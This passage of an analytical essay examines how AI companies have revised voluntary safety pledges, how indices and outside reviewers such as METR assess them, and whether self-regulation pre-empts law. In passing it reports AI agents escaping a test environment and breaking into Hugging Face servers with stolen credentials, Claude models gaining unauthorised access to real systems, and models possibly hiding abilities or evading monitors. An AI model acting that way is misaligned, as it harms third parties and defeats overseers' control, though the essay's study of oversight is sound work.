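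The clearest case of a change that outsiders brought to public attention is Anthropic's decision in March 2025 to drop its promise to work out tests for level 4 before it trained a level 3 model. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, published in the newsletter *Obsolete*, reported the change and asked what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic could not simply update the policy at any time because it had a defined process for changes. Anthropic's web log entry for that revision mentions a new, general commitment to reconsider the thresholds but not the abandoned promise. The longer changelog in the February 2026 policy document does include it.

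In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had narrowed its level 3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees capable of such a theft made little difference to the risk. Anthropic eased the standard in the same month that it first put level 3 safeguards into effect.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The version of 24 February 2026 omits that sentence. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

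The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself is widest for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. It recommends that every developer of such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by leading states, would become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing it. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep central logs of its AI development, and publish reports on the results.

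In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals that it grades itself on. It kept a duty to delay development if it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, or if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match. It has no such duty when a careless rival is close behind, which is the case that worries Anthropic most.

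Anthropic announced the end of the pledge prominently, but some other changes were apparent only from a close comparison of the texts. Williams and Freund noticed that the company had removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explanation, and that it no longer promised an "affirmative case" that it had controlled the risks from a model able to do the work of an entry-level researcher.

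### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. Longer laboratory studies have not shown that the risk is high, and newer models come out before such studies finish. American politics had also turned towards competitiveness, and some of the higher safeguards were more than any one company could put in place. The research institute RAND has described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

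The collective action argument behind this is that if careful developers pause while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their chance to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky (2026) gives a fuller defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He led the rewrite at Anthropic and had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies. He argues that the old pledge distorted the company's judgement. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, it would have had to pause, at great cost to the business, so he felt strong pressure to find that the model had not. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls,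 but he wanted to remove the temptation. He also writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies, and that Anthropic is responsible for letting people think it had bound itself.

On the forum LessWrong, where Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was also posted, a critic replied that nobody has committed to pausing under some condition if they can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky disagrees about how easy it is to make a change. He began pushing for this revision in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. The difficulty was real, but it all came from inside the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz separates two questions that the defence tends to conflate. Breaking a promise may be the right decision, but the company still has to answer for breaking it and for making a promise it was bound to break.

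Williams and Freund at first took a negative view of Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge, but came to see it more favourably. They think dropping it openly was better than keeping it and falling behind, or keeping it and using the footnote, which would have given Anthropic an incentive to play down the extra risk. They still worry that other companies will copy the retreat without the added reporting, and that Anthropic is "grading its own homework".

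That last criticism bears directly on Karnofsky's best argument. If a company is tempted to misjudge its own models because the consequences are serious, one remedy is to remove the consequences and another is to let somebody else judge the models. Karnofsky thinks an outside verdict could still force a pause that did no good, and that suitably independent reviewers are hard to find. But neither objection addresses the distortion he describes, which is as much a reason to use an outside judge as to remove the consequences.

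### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under that version, it could release only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards were applied. The April 2025 version requires sufficient safeguards before the release of any model with "high" capability. A new clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm.

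Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dates from May 2024. In the February 2025 version, the company presented some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic did much the same a year later.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
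|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Delay only if clearly ahead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards | Hold back release of "high" capability models | Hold back release until an internal body accepts the safety case |
| A rival is less careful | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | No general duty to delay | May adjust safeguards, after saying so publicly | May not adopt some safeguards |
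| Who makes the call | A test result triggers the pause | Chief executive and a responsible officer, plus the board and trust if the case leans on rivals' risks | Company leaders, who can override an internal safety group | Company bodies under the executives |

OpenAI's clause has one advantage over Anthropic's new text, because OpenAI would have to acknowledge each retreat publicly. Its weakness is that OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. Karnofsky concedes, about Anthropic's own commitments of this type, that it is very hard for a company to know the state of its competitors' safeguards.

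*Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*, a newsletter essay, portrays Anthropic as the last lab to make its promises depend on what its rivals do. The headlines appeared in that order, but Anthropic's footnote of October 2024 came before both competitors' clauses.

### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compared the frameworks as part of a wider assessment. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asked seven people to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The graders were five AI researchers at universities (David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng), Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth campaign for AI regulation.

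The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, from public material and a survey that it sent to the companies. Each reviewer gave letter grades by area and decided how much weight each indicator deserved. The institute then averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed. The scorecard from the Future of Life Institute gives these results:

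| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very capable systems under control, was the weakest area. The written summary gives C- as the highest grade there, although the best grade on the scorecard is D+.

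The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally near a danger line. Its reviewers judged that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They advised Anthropic to reverse its February revision, yet gave the company the best grade for frameworks. The grade evidently reflects detail and planned audits as well as firmness, so it is not a reliable guide to whether a promise binds.

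Sabina Nong, who led the institute's collection of evidence, told the journalist Krishan that Anthropic would now consider pausing only if its competitors did the same (*The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, 2026). She also said that OpenAI had attached similar conditions and that Google DeepMind and Meta had "voided those commitments entirely". Her summary of Anthropic's policy leaves out the company's duty to delay when it is clearly ahead. Google DeepMind's 2025 wording reads more like a condition than a cancellation, though neither would oblige the company to stop if a rival carried on.

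Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers who gave the grades share its concerns. Four companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer the survey. Mistral objected that the method penalises firms that publish their model weights, and that it is also risky for a few companies to decide privately what is safe for everybody. These points matter for the grades, which depend on judgement, but much less for the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check against successive versions of the frameworks.

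On 7 July 2026 Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) introduced a segment from the national programme *Here & Now*. The written introduction refers only to "a new third-party review", but this is very probably the Index, because the introduction appeared on the same day as the Axios report and gives the same finding. It also describes the companies as backing away "quietly", which fits Anthropic's abandoned promise of March 2025 much better than its revision of February 2026.

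### Display or public argument

The argument that Anthropic's policy was display is strongest for the period before the rewrite. For more than two years Anthropic received credit for a promise that many readers took to be binding, though Karnofsky, who helped design it, did not expect any company to pause for long because of such a policy. In Mayhew's comparison with banknotes, Anthropic withdrew the promise before anyone could redeem it. No regulator or court could have objected, and the outsiders who commented on drafts of the new version did so in private.

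The pledge was more than display. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for biological and chemical weapons without something like the policy, because it obliged many busy teams to cooperate on a shared public goal. He has a stake in the matter, though he readily calls other effects of the policy bad.

The exchange after the rewrite looks more like public argument. Anthropic gave reasons that its critics could attack, Karnofsky answered them at length, and both sides learned something about what the pledge had meant. There is less evidence that the criticism changed the outcome. Anthropic issued version 3.1 in April 2026 after readers asked for clarity, and said the changes did not significantly affect the substance. One of them confirmed that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which places no obligation on it. Version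 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. This does constrain management, and it came weeks after Williams and Freund had complained that outside review would be rare, but Anthropic gave no reason for it. None of the changes it announced up to the end of May restored the pledge.

Anthropic's use of the policy does not fit refeudalisation well. In February 2026 the company concluded that the best way to implement its recommendations was probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers. It did not present the policy as a reason for the public to stop asking for more. Karnofsky hoped that regulators would draw the lesson "We can't leave this up to the companies". Williams and Freund respond that Anthropic has not lobbied for stronger rules as much as this reasoning implies it should.

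The theory that companies regulate themselves to pre-empt legislation explains the timing better. It predicts that they will relax their promises once the threat of legislation fades, and Anthropic named the "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons. But the timing would be the same if the company sincerely wanted regulation and found its promise too hard to keep alone, so the motive can't be inferred from the timing alone. Evidence that voluntary practices become law is mixed. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have adopted requirements for companies to publish a framework, but as Karnofsky observes, they have come nowhere near requiring a pause.

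## Published safety reports and what outsiders can check

Outsiders depend mostly on a company's own reports to find out whether it keeps to its safety framework. The leading companies usually issue a system card with each major model, and Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which cover its models over several months. Readers can check some of the claims in these documents but have to take others on trust.

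### Inside a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one language model with two levels of safeguards. Fable is on general sale and has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

These documents cover a wide range of topics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 9 June for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, discusses tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the product's safeguards, the model's alignment, and "model welfare", meaning whether the model might have interests that count morally. It also gives scores on many tests of ability, including Vending-Bench, in which the model runs a simulated vending machine business.

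Anyone who buys access to Fable can check some of the published results by giving it the questions from a public mathematics or coding test and comparing its score with the published one. They can also try to get round the safeguards. Two days after publishing the June card, Anthropic corrected the setting at which Fable had done best on Vending-Bench from "max effort" to "high effort". Anyone able to run the test at both settings could have caught that mistake.

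Outsiders cannot check much of the rest. One of the biology results comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, whose makers keep the questions private because they deal with dangerous laboratory work. Anthropic's corrections credited the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, with contributing to that evaluation. Readers therefore have a second organisation to trust, but they still cannot repeat the test themselves.

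The split between Fable and Mythos creates a larger gap in what outsiders can check. Fears about weapons and hacking centre on Mythos 5, the model without the extra safeguards, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners in June. A biologist who subscribes to Fable can test how well the safeguards work, but learns little about what the underlying model could do without them.

Readers also have to take the training process on trust. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's size, design, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Companies keep these details secret for commercial reasons, but the details also affect how much a safety score means. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that outsiders can hardly tell whether a good result on an alignment test reflects a safer model or one that has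 learned to do well on such tests. She argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies, because companies do not yet make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

A system card can still reveal things that customers' testing would not have shown. In the June card Anthropic wrote that it had limited Fable's usefulness for building rival frontier models, and that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". A customer who got poor help would not have known why. In the Hacker News discussion of the *System Card*, a reader picked out the passage within an hour of the link going up. By 11 June Anthropic had changed the safeguard so that such requests go to one of its Opus models instead, and had edited the card to describe it as no longer different in nature from Fable's other safeguards. The timing suggests that the reaction,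 which the disclosure made possible, had an effect.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Companies vary widely in how much they disclose, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a rough measure of it. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes the original design, in which researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton chose 100 indicators covering how a company builds a model, how the model works and how people use it. A company got a point for each indicator its disclosures satisfied. In 2023 the researchers scored ten companies, and the highest scores were between 47 and 54. The average rose by 21 points in the next edition, to 58.

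The average score fell to about 41 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), published that December. The researchers had added indicators on data acquisition, usage and monitoring and had scored some less open companies for the first time, so the fall does not mean that every company became more secretive. Seven companies submitted a report on their main model, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from what they could find.

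| Company | Model | Score out of 100 | Who prepared the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | Researchers |
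| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | Researchers |

The three highest-scoring companies in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* sell mainly to other businesses. According to the index's website, such companies earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they build their models. Business customers may ask harder questions before they buy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle, and the researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to go further. Stanford HAI reports that xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their data, the risks of their models or the steps they take against those risks.

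The index counts disclosures and does not check whether they are true. IBM's score of 95 therefore does not mean its model is the safest, and a company that runs excellent safety tests could still lose points for withholding its training data. The researchers disclosed an interest because one of them, Kevin Klyman, joined Google in October 2025, after they had finalised the scores. Newer models have since replaced all those in the table.

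### Google's late model card

The index measures what companies publish but not when, and timing became an issue with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and fifteen other companies had promised to be open about how they assess the risks of their most capable models, and to explain what part governments and other outsiders play. On 25 March 2025, in what it called an experimental release, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public with test results that put it ahead of its rivals but no model card. It published a six-page card about three weeks later and added more detail at the end of April.

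In August 2025, sixty UK MPs and peers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, organised the letter. The signatories wanted Google to define when a model counts as deployed and to commit to publishing the model's safety evaluations by then. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.

Critics could make a precise complaint only because Google had made a promise and the dates were public. They could not enforce the promise, because the Seoul text contains no penalties and does not specify when reports must be published. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published the model card at launch. The letter may have contributed, but by then California had passed a law requiring such reports at release, and the European Union's rules for general-purpose models had begun to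 apply. The change is therefore weak evidence that criticism alone influenced the company.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Members of Parliament could complain that a document was late, but judging its contents takes specialists with access. METR, the testing organisation that advised Anthropic on its first framework, has reviewed the company's claims about risk several times. The most instructive review is of the 186-page Risk Report of August 2026, which covers February to July.

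Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than sixty pages to misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic splits its argument into eight claims that a critic can challenge one at a time. It argues that its models are probably not hiding strong abilities from testers, and that the misbehaviour it knows about would do little harm. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has a severe hidden fault that shapes its behaviour everywhere, but if one did, it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The company lists ways it could be wrong, for example if its models recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes a review of the argument by Claude, the family of models under assessment.

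On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report and described their review as relatively lightweight. METR had more access a year earlier for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when Anthropic supplied internal documents and written answers and let the reviewers interview staff. In 2026 Anthropic kept the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions after hearing its comments.

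The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low in July. But their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough, whereas most of Anthropic's eight claims concern the models' alignment and the company's safeguards. The reviewers' reason will become weaker as models improve. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

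The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for each omission, since an account of how a model evaded a monitor could help others do the same. But someone who read all 186 public pages carefully would still have rated the monitoring too highly and had no way of discovering the error.

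METR had made a similar criticism in May of the section on models automating research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but judged that Anthropic had not shown it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate a key field of research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the document and wrote an updated review in anticipation. The criticism appears to have improved the text, though the risk rating stayed the same.

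In November, METR had deeper access but could show the public less of its evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from automated research was low, but thought it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Its companion study of how far AI is speeding up the company's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on extensive private data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what was withheld, but have to rely on METR's interpretation of it.

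That makes METR's independence important. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too little independence, too few staff, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client would have to step aside. Gyges was responding to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that companies should give outside evaluators standing access like that of bank supervisors, who, unlike METR, have legal authority.

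The criticism of METR's authority is hard to answer, but METR's conduct gives some reassurance about its independence, since it has published unfavourable findings about a company that could have blocked them. Outside scrutiny has also led Anthropic to examine its own conduct more closely. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, because a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, staff found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found no others of similar or worse severity.

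### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn much from company employees, so they depend on how freely those employees may talk. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) collects the first statements about the dismissals. An OpenAI spokesperson said the three had broken company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", and that this amounted to "breaking the trust essential to our work". OpenAI did not identify the information or the recipient.

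The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, answered in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both accounts. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in July, when a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Korbak said that "talking to METR" was his job and that he received no further details.

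Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor what AI systems do. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

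The two accounts differ more on motives than on events. Balesni's defence implies that he did share material, and a company that holds dangerous information needs rules about who may pass it on. But OpenAI has not published the rule that the three broke or the findings of its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have treated a careless email to a supplier the same way. The researchers also feared that the company's statements about the case had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. This is plausible, but outsiders would find it hard to tell when people are holding back disagreement.

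OpenAI had faced a similar dispute two years earlier, over contracts. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned, which for some were worth millions of dollars. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anybody's shares. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the company said it was removing the harsher terms.

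In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial and that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). A hotline is an internal channel, but the signatories had asked for a way to reach outsiders. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, wrote to Altman about the gap between the company's public comments and the reports of its conduct, and asked for details of its whistleblower protections.

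Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign the agreement, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what its researchers could publish about the risks of very capable AI. If he was right, people whose job was to manage public opinion were helping to select the evidence the public would use to form it, much as Habermas describes public relations. Kokotajlo had left in protest, and OpenAI did not comment on his account.

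By the test about criticism, the 2024 dispute went better for the critics than most disputes do. Within weeks of the exposure, OpenAI gave up a power it had written into its contracts. The exposure came from documents leaked to a journalist, not from a published safety report.

A California law in force since January 2026 also protects some staff who report concerns. Developers of the most capable models may not punish employees who work on the gravest risks if they report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a colleague with the power to act. The largest developers must run an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law does not list outside evaluators or journalists as protected recipients, so an employee who takes a concern to METR gets no protection from these provisions, even though METR may be the body best able to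 understand it.

### Whether companies act on outside findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looks at what companies do after third-party evaluations. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and testing organisations had issued between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings. The researchers picked out 211 that were unfavourable, concerned an identifiable model or company, and described something that might count as a hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

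For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found none for 154 of the findings (86 per cent). They could trace some use by policymakers for 40 of the 211 findings (19 per cent), but only one case involved binding action.

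These figures measure only visible responses. A company that fixes a weakness without saying so, or without crediting the people who found it, counts as not having responded, and companies have security reasons to fix some weaknesses quietly. The true rate of response must be at least as high as the study's 14 per cent, and may be much higher. But outsiders who want to know whether an evaluation had any effect face the same lack of evidence as the researchers did. If companies fix most problems silently, they would lose little by reporting the fixes in general terms, so it is fair to criticise them for not doing so.

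The researchers also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up like those used in these industries. The problem they describe arises after METR publishes a review, since METR can say publicly that the evidence is inadequate but cannot require a company to respond.

### What critics gain from the reports

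Despite these limits, many of the sharpest criticisms of AI companies rest on facts that the companies published themselves, as with Anthropic's August Risk Report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which examines the company's report for its bearing on cybersecurity, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after finding that one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests, had left a gap for eleven months. Outsiders could not have known that the earlier rating was too favourable.

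Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights several more disclosures. Anthropic had let its training process grade the reasoning its models write before answering, which worries researchers because a model can learn to write reasoning that looks good and hides what it is doing. The company had also trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had once let agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring or restrictions. A company interested only in prestige would have left out such damaging admissions, so they count against treating Anthropic's Risk Reports as purely staged publicity.

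Anthropic receives detailed criticism because it publishes enough detail to criticise, whereas xAI, which scored 14 points on the Transparency Index, publishes so little that critics can do little more than complain about the lack of information. A company that noticed that disclosure attracts criticism might decide to disclose less. Rules that set a minimum for every company would weaken that incentive.

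Critics also have to work largely within the topics the company chose. Anthropic's Risk Report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Readers can dispute its reasoning on each of these, but the report is of little use to people with other complaints. Few people besides specialists will read all 186 pages, so the argument stays largely quasi-public, in Habermas's term, until somebody brings it to a wider audience.

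In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, published a list of nine complaints against Anthropic. Several drew on the company's own publications, including its estimate that Claude now leads 26 per cent of its AI development work and its withdrawal of the pledge to pause. Another concerned a letter to Congress in which the company blamed the security incidents on a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, a claim it later walked back. Amodei answered at length. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he accepted that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine matters better, including the letter to Congress. He defended the changes to the safety framework as flexibility the company needed.

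## Whether voluntary safety measures weaken support for regulation

The charge of refeudalisation holds only if safety publicity benefits the companies politically, for example by leading voters to stop asking for a law or officials to feel able to do without one. Reading the safety reports cannot settle this, even if they are full of gaps, because it is a claim about their effect on the audience. Researchers have tested this kind of effect most directly in environmental policy, where firms have a long history of voluntary promises.

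### Experiments with environmental promises

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether self-regulation can pre-empt stricter public rules. They ran experiments on three groups that press for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. Audubon, the American bird conservation society, helped them reach the activists. They measured whether a voluntary environmental programme, in which firms accept limits that no law imposes, changed how much government regulation people wanted on six environmental issues.

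Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The change among activists is a little surprising, since they presumably knew more about the issues than most voters and had more reason to be suspicious. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. A likely reason is that a partial programme leaves an obvious need for a law to bind the firms that stayed out.

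If the same holds for AI, joint promises such as those seven companies made to the White House in 2023 should weaken demand for a law more than one company's safety framework does. Firms that publish almost nothing about safety would then help campaigners for legislation.

These results don't show that anybody was fooled, because someone who hears that firms have dealt with part of a problem can sensibly conclude that a costly law is less urgent. Whether that conclusion is right depends on what the programme does, which an experiment on people's reactions cannot establish.

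There is also evidence that voluntary measures can increase support for regulation. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, an article in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, reports two studies of contested business practices such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry. When companies announced that they had changed a practice, public support for a law requiring the change could rise, though the effect depended on people's politics. One explanation is that a company's change draws attention to the problem and signals that it needs a rule.

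The two sets of findings may be compatible. In the first, the law would have gone well beyond the voluntary programme, which may have made the law look excessive. In the second, the law would have required what some companies were already doing, and their example may have made it look practical. If this conjecture is right, AI companies' safety frameworks could raise support for a law that requires every developer to publish one, but lower support for a law that requires developers to pause.

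### Why a modest offer can be enough

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, show how pre-emption can work even if everybody understands what is going on. Their model starts from the time and money ordinary citizens need to campaign for a binding rule, since they have to find one another, learn the subject, raise money and lobby.

The firm first decides how far to restrain itself. Citizens then decide whether to organise, and if they do, the political process produces a rule. The firm can therefore avoid a rule while offering citizens less than the law would have given them, as long as the remaining improvement isn't worth the effort of organising.

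Economists had already studied how established businesses keep competitors out, usually by making the market less attractive to them. In this model, politics is the market and citizens are the possible newcomers. The firm keeps citizens out of politics by improving their situation outside it.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a factory pollutes a river and can clean up its waste in steps. The benefit of *s* steps to the people living downstream is 20*s* − *s*², in thousands of pounds, so each step helps them less than the one before. Each step costs the factory £10,000. If the residents spend £20,000 on organising, they will win a law that requires six steps.

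Six steps are worth 120 − 36 = 84 to the residents. After paying for the campaign they keep 64. Four steps are worth 80 − 16 = 64. So if the factory voluntarily takes four steps, the residents gain nothing by organising, and if it does slightly more than four, they are better off staying at home. The factory spends about 40 instead of 60. The offer it has to make depends on what a campaign would cost:

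| Cost of organising | Steps the factory must offer | Value to residents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 84 |
| 9 | 5 | 75 |
| 20 | 4 | 64 |
| 33 | 3 | 51 |
| 48 | 2 | 36 |
| 84 | 0 | 0 |

Maxwell and his co-authors conclude, in answer to critics of self-regulation, that pre-emption can leave the public better off. In the example, residents who get slightly more than four steps do better than if they had campaigned for the law, because they save the cost of the campaign. Critics who compare only the four steps with the law's six leave out that cost. The factory also does better. Counting everyone's gains and costs, the voluntary arrangement is worth 64 − 40 = 24, and the law is worth 84 − 60 − 20 = 4.

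But the table also shows that almost all of the saving goes to the factory, and that the residents' share depends on how credibly they can threaten to organise. If a campaign would cost them 84, the factory need not offer anything. Anything that makes organising harder, such as keeping the subject obscure, therefore makes the voluntary offer worse.

The welfare result also requires that residents know how many steps the factory has taken. If it announces four and takes two, the residents stay at home believing that they have 64 when they have 36. This is the weakest part of the argument when applied to AI, because outsiders often can't check how many steps a company has taken, as METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report showed.

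A further problem arises if the firm can go back on its offer. Suppose the factory later drops from four steps to three. At the original organising cost of 20, the residents would start a campaign. But if their group has broken up and starting again would cost 33, they will accept three steps. A voluntary measure can therefore lower the standard people will later accept, even if the firm's original promise was sincere.

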